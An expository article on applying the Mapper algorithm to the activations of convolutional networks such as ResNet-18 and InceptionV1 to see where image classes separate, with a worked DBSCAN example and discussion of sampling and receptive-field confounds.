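# Using the Mapper algorithm to visualise how classes separate across the layers of convolutional networks

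## Background: layers, activations and class separation

Mapper is an algorithm that summarises a large set of high-dimensional points as a graph of nodes and connecting lines. Each node is a cluster of similar points, and a line joins two clusters that share some of their points. Since about 2018, researchers have used methods of this kind on image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and output a label such as "horse" or "deer". These classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which compute the label in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a large set of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A Mapper graph of those numbers shows how the photographs group together at that layer, and a series of graphs, one per layer, gives some idea of where in the network the horses and the deer separate.

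### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer turns these into a new stack of grids, the next layer turns that stack into another, and so on. To get one number in one new grid, a layer takes a small window of its input, often 3 × 3 positions, from all the input grids at once. It multiplies each number in the window by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative total by zero. For input grids $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the value in the new grid $k$ at position $(i, j)$ is

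$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{d}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,d}(u,v)\, x_d(i+u,\, j+v)\Big),$$

where $d$ runs over the input grids and $u$ and $v$ each run over −1, 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constants $b$. The weights are the same at every position, so a set of weights that gives a high value for a vertical edge in one corner gives the same high value for that edge in the middle.

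Each set of weights produces one new grid, called a channel. A layer with c channels of n × m positions therefore produces c × n × m numbers for a single image, which together form the activation tensor. The c values at one position, one from each channel, form a vector called a spatial activation. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019), which presents an early and much-used system for browsing mapper graphs of activations, gives the example of a middle layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels. One photograph yields 196 spatial activations in that layer, each a point in a 512-dimensional space.

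The receptive field of a spatial activation is the part of the image it depends on. With 3 × 3 windows in every layer, a value in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A value in the second layer depends on 3 × 3 first-layer values, which cover 5 × 5 pixels, and in the third layer the field is 7 × 7. Networks also shrink their grids, usually by skipping every other position, and after each such step the field grows twice as fast. In the last layers it can be wider than the image.

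Each spatial activation carries the label of the image it came from, even if its receptive field contains nothing typical of that label. A few pixels of grass look the same under a horse as under a deer, so no method of analysis can separate these activations by class in an early layer, because they don't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

### The networks and the images

Much of the evidence on class separation comes from ResNet-18, a network of 18 layers, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 images each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It uses 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. ResNet is short for "residual network". Before residual networks, adding layers beyond a certain depth made networks perform worse, even on their training images, although the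 extra layers could in principle have passed their input along unchanged. Residual networks have shortcuts that add the output of one layer to the input of another, usually two layers further on, which made it possible to train networks of up to a thousand layers. Rathore and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 for 200 passes through the data and reached 93.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The other main pairing, ImageNet and InceptionV1, is larger. ImageNet holds over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. A yearly contest used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1,000 training images each. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won that contest in 2014. It contains nine "inception modules", each running several kinds of convolution side by side on the same input and stacking the results. From early to late, the modules are named 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. The number of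 channels grows along the way, from 256 in 3a to 480 in 3b and 512 in 4a.

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a Mapper graph can show the exact mix of labels in every cluster. ImageNet has a thousand, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and the full mix is too long to take in, so Rathore and colleagues list only the three most common classes in each cluster. Their ImageNet examples are therefore often about visual features that many classes share, such as legs or faces, while the clearer examples of one class separating from another come from CIFAR-10.

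### Class separation

Class separation is the degree to which activations from images of different classes lie in different regions of a layer's activation space. Each layer has its own degree of class separation because the same images produce a different set of activations at each layer.

Some class separation is expected at the end of the network. ResNet-18 and InceptionV1 both finish by averaging the activations over all spatial positions and applying a single linear step to the average. If such a network labels 93% of its test images correctly, the averages for most horses must lie on one side of a flat boundary and the averages for most deer on the other. Individual positions need not separate this way, because a patch of background can stay ambiguous up to the last layer while the image's average still falls on the correct side. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the classes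 separate steadily from the first layer on or stay mixed until late and then separate quickly.

A network's depth seems to affect where classes separate. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) studied how the shape of a data set changes through a network's layers, counting features such as separate pieces and holes. Shallow networks mostly bent and stretched the data and changed those counts only in their final layers, while deep ones spread the changes more evenly. The layer at which two classes separate therefore cannot be determined from the task alone, and it may differ between two networks that do the same task equally well.

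Knowing where two classes separate can help explain why a network confuses them. If they don't separate at any layer, the network has probably not learned a feature that distinguishes them. If they separate clearly at some layer but the network still confuses them in its answers, the problem is more likely to be in later layers or in particular images that fall on the wrong side of the split. For this second case, Rathore and colleagues suggest widening the layers after the split or adding training images of the two classes. These are sensible proposals, but not established results.

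Looking inside a network can also reveal confusions that nobody would have thought to check for. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis* (2018) examined how VGG16, a 16-layer network from Oxford, represents photographs of cats and dogs, and found a group of these photographs that the network had labelled as chimpanzees and other apes.

### Topological data analysis

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and squeezing, but not tearing or gluing. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post from early 2025 on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea with two digits. A 0 can be stretched into an ellipse or a circle and still have one loop, but stretching cannot give it the two loops of an 8. Topological data analysis applies this idea to scattered data points, which may lie along a loop, form separate clumps or branch.

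*A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli, 2025) describes persistent homology and Mapper as the field's two main tools. Persistent homology produces a list of intervals recording the distance scales at which the components and loops of a point cloud appear and vanish. Mapper produces a graph that a person can look at. This graph is useful for studying class separation because it shows how clusters connect as well as what they contain. For example, two classes may share a cluster from which two chains of clusters lead away, one for each class. A single score for the layer would not show this arrangement. The usual construction does not use class labels. Researchers add them afterwards, as colours or lists, so the labels cannot be the reason that classes occupy different branches.

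### From weights to activations to language

Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced Mapper in 2007 and tested it on three-dimensional shapes. Early uses were mostly in biology and medicine, including studies of gene expression in tumours. Madukpe and colleagues found very few publications on Mapper before 2015, a sharp rise in 2019 and a peak in 2024.

Some of the first mapper graphs of neural networks were graphs of weights, which are easy to mistake for graphs of activations. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018), in *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, treated each 3 × 3 grid of weights in a convolutional layer as one point with nine coordinates. They trained a small network 100 separate times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and pooled the first-layer grids. The mapper graph was a circle. Going round it, one meets one edge detector after another,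 each turned a little further than the last, and the grids are close to the function

$$f_\theta(x,y) = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$$

with $x$ and $y$ each taking the values −1, 0 and 1. Persistent homology confirmed the loop. Earlier work had found the same circle in 3 × 3 patches of ordinary photographs, so the network had arrived at a known regularity of natural images.

The companion paper, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, reports that the circle is the dominant structure in layers 2 to 12 of VGG16, with more complicated patterns also appearing in several of the deeper layers. To test whether the circle is useful, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson fixed a network's first layer to a perfect circle of edge detectors, trained the other layers on MNIST and measured the network's accuracy on photographs of house numbers.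 It was 28%, compared with 11% for a network trained in the normal way and 12% for one with a random first layer. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the circle helped considerably, but the network still misclassified most of the images.

Both papers also follow the first-layer circle through training on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, but they report different timings. *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* reports that the circle is present after 200 training steps and lasts until roughly step 900, whereas the companion paper reports that it appears at step 400 and breaks apart at step 500. If these are the same runs, as they seem to be, then the same people interpreted the same graphs differently, which is a risk with any graph judged by eye.

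Analysing the weights does not directly show how classes separate, because the weights stay the same for every input image and a grid of weights has no class. The number of grids available as data points depends only on the architecture, so adding more photographs would not increase it. The first layer of VGG16 has 192 grids, which is too few for Mapper to find any significant structure.

According to *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), Maxime Gabella later ran Mapper on the weights leading into each neuron of a small network, recorded at every step of its training on MNIST. The graph for the output layer had ten branches. That layer has one neuron per digit, so the branches show the weights of ten neurons diverging during training, not images of different digits separating.

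*Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis* is an early attempt to visualise class separation from activations. It uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 500 from each of five cat breeds and five dog breeds. It represents each photograph as a single point with more than 100,000 coordinates, taken from VGG16's thirteenth convolutional layer and third fully connected layer. Nearly all the coordinates come from the convolutional layer, whose complete activation tensor has 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 entries. Rathore and colleagues used a smaller unit, the spatial activation, with 300,000 images and nine layers of InceptionV1. Most later work on convolutional networks has also used spatial activations, including *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* by Purvine and colleagues (2022). That paper added scores for how well a graph separates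 classes.

The method does not require images. *TopoAct* included mapper graphs of BERT, a language model, built from the activations of about 80,000 words and punctuation marks. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) applies Mapper to text embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent whole passages, to study ambiguous cases. The LessWrong post applied a variant of Mapper to GPT-2-small, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. It did not use raw activations because, according to the post, they yield limited insight in large language models.

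The closest parallel to class separation in image networks comes from *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *TopoAct*. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 4,872 words in context, mostly prepositions, each with one of 57 roles such as time or location. At layer 3, the clusters grouped words by spelling, whatever their role. At layer 7, most clusters held a single role, but many roles were still spread over several clusters. By layer 12, these scattered clusters had largely merged. Because the model was trained to distinguish the roles, some order at layer 12 was expected, so the partial grouping at layer 7 is more informative. Yan and colleagues also note that earlier studies either looked at one mapper graph at a time or compared several by hand. Their software aligns two graphs automatically, using the data points their clusters share.

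## Turning a layer's activations into a set of points

Mapper takes a list of points that all have the same number of coordinates. A convolutional layer produces one activation tensor per image, so researchers have to decide how to cut the tensors into points before they can draw any graph. Most of them cut each tensor into spatial activations. Suppose there are N images, image $i$ has the tensor $A_i$ and the class label $y_i$, and $S_i$ is the set of p positions taken from it. The point cloud is then

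$$X = \{\,A_i(\cdot,u,v) \;:\; i=1,\dots,N,\ (u,v)\in S_i\,\},$$

where $A_i(\cdot,u,v)$ is the spatial activation at position $(u,v)$. Written as a table, the cloud has Np rows and c columns, one per channel. Nothing in a row records where in the image it came from. Every row inherits the label $y_i$ of its image, so five positions from a photograph of a horse become five points labelled "horse".

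### Which positions to take

For each image, Rathore and colleagues picked one position at random from the grid, excluding the edges. At an edge, part of the layer's window extends past the border, where there are no real values, so the result partly reflects the border instead of the picture. A 14 × 14 grid without its outer ring has 144 positions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) had already used the same sampling rule on a million ImageNet images to lay out the activations of InceptionV1 as a map.

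A random draw does not depend on what is in the picture. If a horse fills 40% of a photograph, about 60% of the draws will be centred on something else, but those points will still be labelled as horses in the cloud.

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine and colleagues add several alternatives to the random draw. One keeps all positions. Another keeps the position whose vector has the largest L2 norm (its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_c^2}$). The others keep the top 1 or top 5 positions for the image's foreground or background.

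The largest-norm rule picks the place where the layer responds most strongly, which may not be on the labelled object. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis* includes heat maps of VGG16's highest activations. These were on a wheelbarrow in a photograph of a tiger cat, on a scarf in one of an Egyptian cat, and on the cage bars in one of a cougar. A heat map doesn't show quite the same thing as a norm, but a largest-norm point from the first photograph could easily represent the wheelbarrow and still be labelled "tiger cat".

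The foreground rules are meant to avoid this by finding the object first. For CIFAR-10, Purvine and colleagues used grabCut, a routine that separates object from background mainly by colour and contrast. For ImageNet, they used DeepLabV3, a neural network that assigns each pixel to an object category or to the background. Neither tool needs the image's class label. But DeepLabV3 has learned to recognise categories, so on ImageNet the choice of points depends partly on what a second network has learned.

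Both tools mark pixels, but a layer has a coarser grid of positions, so each position is weighted by how much of its receptive field is foreground. In *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations*, Zhou, Jenne and colleagues applied this method to ResNet-18. For each CIFAR-10 image, they kept the position whose receptive field had the largest percentage of foreground pixels. They also built a second set of point clouds from random positions.

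### How large the clouds become

ResNet-18 has an initial convolutional layer that takes the pixels as input, followed by 16 more in its residual blocks. In the version commonly used for 32 × 32 images, the grid starts at full size and halves in width and height three times, while the number of channels doubles each time. The table gives the last layer at each grid size and the number of points that 50,000 images produce if every grid position counts as a point.

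| Layer | Channels | Positions per image | Receptive field in pixels | Points from all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 11 × 11 | 51.2 million |
| 8 | 128 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 25 × 25 | 12.8 million |
| 12 | 256 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 53 × 53 | 3.2 million |
| 16 | 512 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 109 × 109 | 800,000 |

Taking one position per image instead gives 50,000 points for each of these layers, and taking the top 5 gives 250,000. *Mapper Interactive* (2020), which presents a software package for computing mapper graphs, includes a data set of 3 million points in 256 dimensions from an intermediate layer of ResNet-18, which is consistent with the row for layer 12.

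Clouds of tens of millions of points are hard to process. The largest cloud in the *Mapper Interactive* speed tests had 10 million random vectors of 128 values. It took 29 minutes to process, and a competing package ran out of memory on it. Layer 4 of ResNet-18 has five times as many points. ImageNet can produce even more. Rathore and colleagues used 300,000 of its images, and all positions of a 14 × 14 layer would have given them 58.8 million points. Even with one point per image, they needed servers with at least 128 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory, and a single layer took 15 to 30 minutes.

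Purvine and colleagues do not mention sampling from their full sets. Their script names refer to batches, which suggests that they processed the images in portions. It is unclear whether a graph of "all positions" comes from one portion or the whole set. This matters because points in a smaller sample lie further apart, so the same clustering settings can give different clusters.

Using one point per image also means that the cloud contains the same images at every layer, so a researcher can follow an image from one graph to the next. Zhou and colleagues rely on this when they measure the distance between two layers' graphs.

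### What each rule does to the test

Taking several positions per image makes single-class clusters easier to find, largely regardless of how well the layer separates the classes. At layer 4, the receptive fields of two neighbouring positions share ten of their eleven columns of pixels, so their vectors will often be close together. In the graphs of Rathore and colleagues, five close points are enough to start a cluster. With the same setting, the top 5 positions of one photograph could form a cluster by themselves, and it would contain only one class because all five points inherited the same label. The problem is worse in a graph built from all positions. A cluster of horse points therefore can't be read as evidence that horses lie together without counting how many different horses are in it.

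The meaning of the foreground rules also changes with depth. In an early layer, a large object contains many positions whose whole receptive field is foreground. They all score 100%, so the choice among them depends on how the program breaks ties. In layer 16, the nominal receptive field is 109 pixels wide and covers the entire 32 × 32 image from each of the 16 positions, so a simple count of foreground pixels would give them all the same percentage. The method can rank these positions meaningfully only if it counts a smaller region or gives the central pixels more weight.

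For the same reason, the vector of a "background" point in a late layer can depend on the horse as well as on the grass around it. If background points separate by class in layer 16, the network may have spread information about the object across the grid, or the classes may have different surroundings. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the example of water and buildings, which make it easy to tell a fireboat from a streetcar. The background rule is a cleaner check in an early layer, where the receptive fields are small enough to miss the object entirely.

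### The receptive-field confound

None of the sampling rules removes the difficulty already met with the patch of grass under a horse or a deer: a spatial activation cannot contain more information about the class than the pixels in its receptive field. Written with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another,

$$I(y;\,a) \;\le\; I(y;\,x_{\text{patch}}),$$

where $a$ is the spatial activation, $x_{\text{patch}}$ is the patch of image it depends on and $y$ is the label.

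At layer 4 of ResNet-18, that patch is 11 × 11 pixels, about 12% of a CIFAR-10 image. Some patches of this size will contain an eye or a wheel, but many will contain brown fur that could belong to a horse, a deer or a dog. If the points of these classes overlap, the network may not yet have computed the features that separate them, or the patches may not contain enough information for any features to separate them. The graph looks the same in both cases. Choosing foreground positions helps avoid patches of grass and sky, but it doesn't make the patches larger.

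*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* found the same limit with a different method. It estimated which classes each group of activations supports, and in early layers the estimates were very small and the leading classes fairly arbitrary. The paper attributes this to low-level features, such as textures, being weak evidence of the class without their context.

The confound also affects comparisons between layers. The features change from layer 4 to layer 16, but each point also covers a larger area of the image. If the graph is mixed at layer 4 and branches at layer 16, the larger area alone could explain some of the difference.

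An untrained network is a good control because its receptive fields grow with depth just as they do in a trained network, but it has learned nothing about classes. *Categorical Perception* (2020) made this comparison with images of cats and dogs, using an index of how strongly each layer reflects the two categories. In the untrained network, the index stayed flat across the layers. In the trained network, the first convolutional layers scored about the same as the untrained network, the intermediate layers showed some effect of the categories, and the last layers showed a much stronger one. So larger receptive fields don't produce class structure without training. The same control would work for Mapper, although the index is not a mapper graph. One could build the graphs for an untrained ResNet-18 with the same images and positions, and see whether any branches appear.

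### One vector per image

Another way to avoid the confound is to keep the whole tensor. Representational similarity measures, which score how similarly two layers arrange the same images, usually start by unfolding each tensor into one long row. This gives a table with N rows and c × n × m columns. For layer 4 of ResNet-18, the table has 50,000 rows of 65,536 numbers. The cloud of all positions contains the same 3.3 billion numbers, arranged as 51.2 million rows of 64.

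In the unfolded table, the label describes everything in its row, so if horses and deer are mixed there, the small size of a patch cannot be the reason. An image's raw pixels also contain what a person needs to tell a horse from a deer, yet the distances between photographs' pixels do not separate them neatly by class. Mixed classes in an unfolded early layer would therefore reflect how the network has arranged the information.

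Unfolding ties every value to a position. If a horse moves a few pixels to the left, its activations move to other columns, and two pictures of the same horse can be far apart. A cloud of spatial activations doesn't have this problem, since the same feature gives a similar vector wherever it occurs. Unfolding also gives fewer points, only one per image. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis* used whole-layer vectors and had 5,000 points for its 5,000 photographs. An unfolded cloud shows whether whole images of different classes lie apart, while a cloud of spatial activations shows whether the local features found in them do.

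### Training images and test images

Most of the mapper graphs described here use images on which the network was trained. Purvine and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 graphs from the 50,000 training images, and so did Zhou and colleagues. *Mapper Interactive* also used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the size of the training set, for its graph of the last layer. For their persistent homology experiments, which use the largest-norm rule, Purvine and colleagues used test images instead. Because those experiments differ from their mapper graphs in both images and method, agreement or disagreement between the two is hard to interpret.

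The ImageNet studies are less explicit about where their images come from, but the number of images per class is a good indication. The contest's validation set has 50 images per class and its test set has 100. Rathore and colleagues used 300 per class, so at least half of theirs must come from the training set. Purvine and colleagues used 1,300 per class. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis* calls its images validation images, but it uses 500 per breed, ten times as many as the validation set contains.

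This matters because training pushes the network to separate these images. A large convolutional network can even learn a training set whose labels are random. Its last layer would then have to separate the "classes" well enough for the final step to distinguish them, although the images in each class share only a label, and a mapper graph of the training images might show tidy branches. Separation among training images shows that the network has fitted them, but showing that it has learned a difference between horses and deer requires images of both that were not used in training.

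Networks of this kind usually label nearly all of their training images correctly by the end of training, so a graph built from those images also shows few of the network's mistakes. Rathore and colleagues report a test accuracy of 93.24% for ResNet-18, which means it gets 676 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Anyone who wants to use the graph to find out why the network confuses two classes needs those 676 images in it. Rathore and colleagues caution that their examples are specific to the images and activations they chose, and that the stability of the results under other choices needs further analysis.

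Building a CIFAR-10 graph from the test images would take little computing, since there are only 10,000. Their point cloud would be sparser than the training set's, with 1,000 points per class instead of 5,000, so the clustering settings would need adjusting. A fairer comparison would use a graph of 10,000 training images in the same class proportions, so that the number of points could not explain any difference between the graphs.

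## From points to a graph: the Mapper algorithm step by step

Clustering a whole point cloud at once works badly if the classes touch. Suppose horse and deer points come close together in one small region but lie far apart everywhere else. A program that links near neighbours will join the two classes through that region and return a single cluster. Mapper first cuts the cloud into overlapping slices, then clusters each slice separately and connects clusters that share points. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007), in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, called this "partial clustering" and noted that it works with any clustering algorithm.

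### Lens, cover, clusters and edges

Mapper starts with a function f, called the lens, that gives each point in the cloud X a single number. In studies of activations, the lens is usually the L2 norm, which measures how strongly the layer responds at a position. *Mapper Interactive* also offers local density, eccentricity (roughly, how far a point lies from the rest of the cloud) and any single coordinate of the data.

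The norm reduces 512 numbers to one, so two activations can have the same norm and point in completely different directions. This does little harm, because the lens only determines which points go into a slice together, and the clustering within the slice uses all 512 coordinates. The norm would be a problem as a lens if nearly all activations had almost the same norm, as random vectors in high dimensions do, because tiny differences would then decide which slice a point belongs to. Rathore and colleagues found that the norms of activations in the nine modules of InceptionV1 vary much more than those of random vectors with the same number of coordinates. They suggest this is because about a third of the entries in an activation are zero and the activations probably fill only a low-dimensional part of the space.

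The next choice is the cover, a set of overlapping intervals $V_1, \dots, V_n$ that together contain all the lens values. Usually the intervals have equal lengths, and each shares a fixed fraction q of its length with the next. If the lens values run from a to b, the interval number k is

$$V_k = [\,m_k - r,\; m_k + r\,], \qquad m_k = a + \Big(k - \tfrac12\Big)\frac{b-a}{n}, \qquad r = \frac{b-a}{2n(1-q)}.$$

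This is the formula in *Source code for kmapper.cover*, from KeplerMapper, the Python package on which both *TopoAct* and *Mapper Interactive* build. The centres $m_k$ don't depend on the overlap q, so increasing q only widens the intervals. With 70 intervals and 30% overlap, a setting Rathore and colleagues used, each interval covers about 2% of the range of norms, and about 43% of the range, rather than 30%, lies in two intervals at once.

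Some packages can also choose intervals that each contain the same number of points. With two lens functions, the intervals become overlapping rectangles.

Each interval defines a slice of the cloud, its preimage under the lens:

$$f^{-1}(V_k) = \{\,x \in X : f(x) \in V_k\,\}.$$

A point whose lens value lies in an overlap belongs to two slices. Mapper runs the clustering algorithm on each slice, and every cluster becomes a node of the graph. An edge joins two nodes if their clusters share at least one point. Clusters from the same slice never share points, so all edges come from points in the overlaps.

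Write $\mathcal C(S)$ for the clusters that the algorithm finds in a set of points S. The nodes and edges of the mapper graph are then

$$\overline{\mathcal U} = \bigcup_{k=1}^{n} \mathcal C\big(f^{-1}(V_k)\big), \qquad E = \big\{\{C, D\} : C, D \in \overline{\mathcal U},\; C \neq D,\; C \cap D \neq \emptyset\big\}.$$

Babus and Nasrin (2026), in *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations*, define the same graph in topological terms, as the 1-skeleton of the nerve of $\overline{\mathcal U}$, which they call the refined pullback cover. The nerve of a family of sets has a node for each set, an edge for each pair of sets that share a point, a filled triangle for each three sets that share a point, and so on. The 1-skeleton, or one-dimensional nerve, keeps only the nodes and edges. If the overlap is below 50%, no point lies in three intervals, so there are no triangles to discard.

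The whole procedure is short enough to write out:

```
input: points X, lens f, intervals V_1 ... V_n, radius ε, minPts

nodes = empty list
for k = 1 to n:
    S = all points x in X with f(x) in V_k
    for each cluster C in DBSCAN(S, ε, minPts):
        add C to nodes

edges = empty list
for each pair of nodes C, D:
    if C and D share at least one point:
        add the edge C–D with weight |C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|

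return nodes, edges
```

### How DBSCAN forms the clusters

Both *TopoAct* and *Mapper Interactive* use DBSCAN for the clustering step, but hierarchical clustering appears about twice as often in the studies listed by Madukpe and colleagues, most of which come from outside machine learning.

Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, built DBSCAN on the idea that a cluster is a region where points are denser than around it. The user sets a clustering radius ε and a minimum number of points, minPts. The neighbourhood of a point x in the slice S is

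$$N_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,y \in S : \lVert x - y \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

which includes x itself. If the neighbourhood contains at least minPts points, x is a core point.

The algorithm picks any core point and puts it in a new cluster with its whole neighbourhood. If an added point is also a core point, the algorithm adds that point's neighbourhood too, and it continues until the cluster stops growing. A border point lies in the neighbourhood of a core point but is not a core point, so it joins the cluster without extending it. The algorithm then starts a new cluster from an unused core point. Points that end up in no cluster are noise, and Mapper leaves them out of the graph for that slice.

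DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, which is useful when nobody knows how many groups to expect in a layer. It can also find clusters of any shape, because it links core points that are within ε of each other into chains. The two ends of a long cluster can therefore be much further apart than ε, and a thin bridge of core points is enough to merge two large groups. A border point within ε of core points from two clusters joins the cluster that the algorithm finds first, so the order of the rows can slightly change cluster membership.

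Because DBSCAN runs separately on each slice, a point near the end of an interval loses the neighbours that lie outside that interval. A point in the overlap can therefore be a core point in one slice and noise in the next. It then creates no edge, because it belongs to a cluster in only one slice. As a result, two clusters can lie next to each other in activation space without an edge between them.

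Ester and colleagues also suggest choosing ε by computing the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, sorting these distances and plotting them. The curve usually has a bend that separates the points in dense regions from the isolated ones, and the distance at the bend is a reasonable ε. Rathore and colleagues used this method with the fifth nearest neighbour for some of their graphs.

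### A worked example with twelve points

This example has two classes, horse and deer, in a plane. The six horse points, H1 to H6, lie on a ray from the origin at distances 1 to 6. The six deer points, D1 to D6, lie at the same distances on a second ray, 60° from the first. The lens is the L2 norm, which is a point's distance from the origin. The intervals are [−0.2, 2.2], [1.8, 4.2] and [3.8, 6.2], and DBSCAN uses ε = 1.5 and minPts = 2.

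KeplerMapper's formula gives exactly these intervals when the range is 0 to 6, the number of intervals is three and the overlap is one sixth. By default, the program would instead set the ends of the range to the smallest and largest lens values, 1 and 6. No point would then fall in an overlap, and the graph would have five nodes and no edges.

Neighbouring points on the same ray are 1 apart. For a horse at length i and a deer at length j, the law of cosines gives

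$$d(H_i, D_j) = \sqrt{i^2 + j^2 - 2ij\cos 60^\circ} = \sqrt{i^2 + j^2 - ij}.$$

When the two lengths are equal, the distance equals that length, so H1 and D1 are 1 apart, H2 and D2 are 2 apart, and H6 and D6 are 6 apart. H1 and D1 are the only horse and deer within 1.5 of each other, since even H1 and D2 are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart.

Because minPts is 2 and counts the point itself, any point with at least one neighbour is a core point. Each cluster is therefore a set of points linked by steps of at most 1.5.

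| Interval | Points in the slice | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.2, 2.2] | H1, H2, D1, D2 | {H1, H2, D1, D2} |
| [1.8, 4.2] | H2, H3, H4, D2, D3, D4 | {H2, H3, H4} and {D2, D3, D4} |
| [3.8, 6.2] | H4, H5, H6, D4, D5, D6 | {H4, H5, H6} and {D4, D5, D6} |

In the first slice, H2 links to H1, H1 to D1, and D1 to D2, so all four points form one mixed cluster. The second slice contains neither H1 nor D1. Its closest horse and deer are H2 and D2, which are 2 apart, so the classes form separate clusters. In the third slice, horses and deer are at least 4 apart.

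The graph therefore has five nodes. Call the mixed one the core, the two from the second slice "near horse" and "near deer", and the two from the third slice "far horse" and "far deer". Four of the ten possible pairs share a point:

| Nodes | Shared point | Points in the two clusters together | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core and near horse | H2 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Core and near deer | D2 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
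| Near horse and far horse | H4 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Near deer and far deer | D4 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

The result is a mixed core with two single-class branches of two nodes each:

```
far horse — near horse — core — near deer — far deer
```

If DBSCAN ran on all twelve points at once with the same settings, it would return one cluster, because the link between H1 and D1 connects everything. Slicing by length confines that link to the first slice.

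The mixed core contains both horses and deer, but each class still lies on its own ray, and a straight line through the origin between the two rays would separate them. A network's final linear step could therefore label all twelve points correctly. A mixed node only means that DBSCAN could connect the two classes through a chain of nearby points, so a network can have a mixed core in a late layer and still be highly accurate.

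Without the labels, the graph is a chain of five nodes. We can identify the middle node as a core by its mix of labels and its position on the lens, because the lengths increase in both directions from it. A third class on a ray 60° to the other side of the horses would add a third branch to the core, making the fork visible from the edges alone.

### The Reeb graph

Mapper adapts an older construction, the Reeb graph, to scattered points. The Reeb graph applies to a continuous shape with a continuous function on it. For example, if the shape is a pair of trousers hanging upright and the function is height, a horizontal cut at the waist gives one closed curve, and a cut at the knees gives two, one for each leg. The Reeb graph shrinks each curve to a point. As the height varies, these points trace one line for the waist and two for the legs, with a fork where the legs begin.

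A cut $f^{-1}(t)$ contains all points of the shape where the function has the value t. The Reeb graph collapses each connected piece of a cut to a single point. A finite set of points would have almost none at any exact value, so Mapper uses slices over intervals instead of cuts at single values, and clusters instead of connected pieces. Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, describe the mapper graph as a "pixelized" Reeb graph, with the cover setting the resolution.

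If the two rays are full lines starting at the origin, their Reeb graph is a V. The rays have two separate points at every positive length, and the branches meet only at length 0. The mapper graph has the same two branches, but its core covers lengths up to 2.2. The graph can locate the split only to within one interval, and the clustering radius moves the split further out because DBSCAN still joins the rays at length 1.

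Loops appear in a similar way. Rathore and colleagues illustrate them with points scattered around a circle, using distance from the lowest point as the lens and covering its range with three intervals. The bottom interval gives one cluster, the middle gives two (the left and right sides), and the top gives one. The four nodes form a ring, as the Reeb graph of a circle does.

Carrière and Oudot proved that the branches and holes of a mapper graph correspond to a subset of those in the Reeb graph. One can predict from the intervals which of them will appear in the mapper graph, and as the intervals shrink, the mapper graph converges to the Reeb graph. The theorem is about a continuous shape, with true connected pieces in place of clusters, so it doesn't show that every branch in a mapper graph of activations is real. For activations, DBSCAN estimates the connected pieces from a sample. If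 the sample is thin in some region, DBSCAN can break one piece into two and create a branch that the Reeb graph doesn't have. Carrière and Oudot extend their results to point clouds, but they only approximate the list of branches and holes, and further steps are needed to ensure that the list belongs to an actual mapper graph.

The activations of a layer also may not lie on a continuous shape. The Reeb graph is therefore much more useful for explaining what kind of structure Mapper is meant to find than for guaranteeing that a given graph is correct.

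### How to read the drawing

The algorithm produces a list of nodes and a list of edges, and a separate program positions them on the page. Most packages use a force-directed layout, which treats each edge as a spring, makes the nodes repel each other, and moves them until the forces roughly balance. This keeps connected nodes close together and spreads out the rest, so branches and loops are easy to see.

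Distances between nodes in the drawing do not represent distances in activation space, because the layout program receives only the nodes and edges, and sometimes the edge weights. In the twelve-point example, Mapper would return the same five nodes and four edges for any angle between the rays from 45° to 97°, although the distance between the outermost horse and deer is 4.6 at 45° and 9.0 at 97°.

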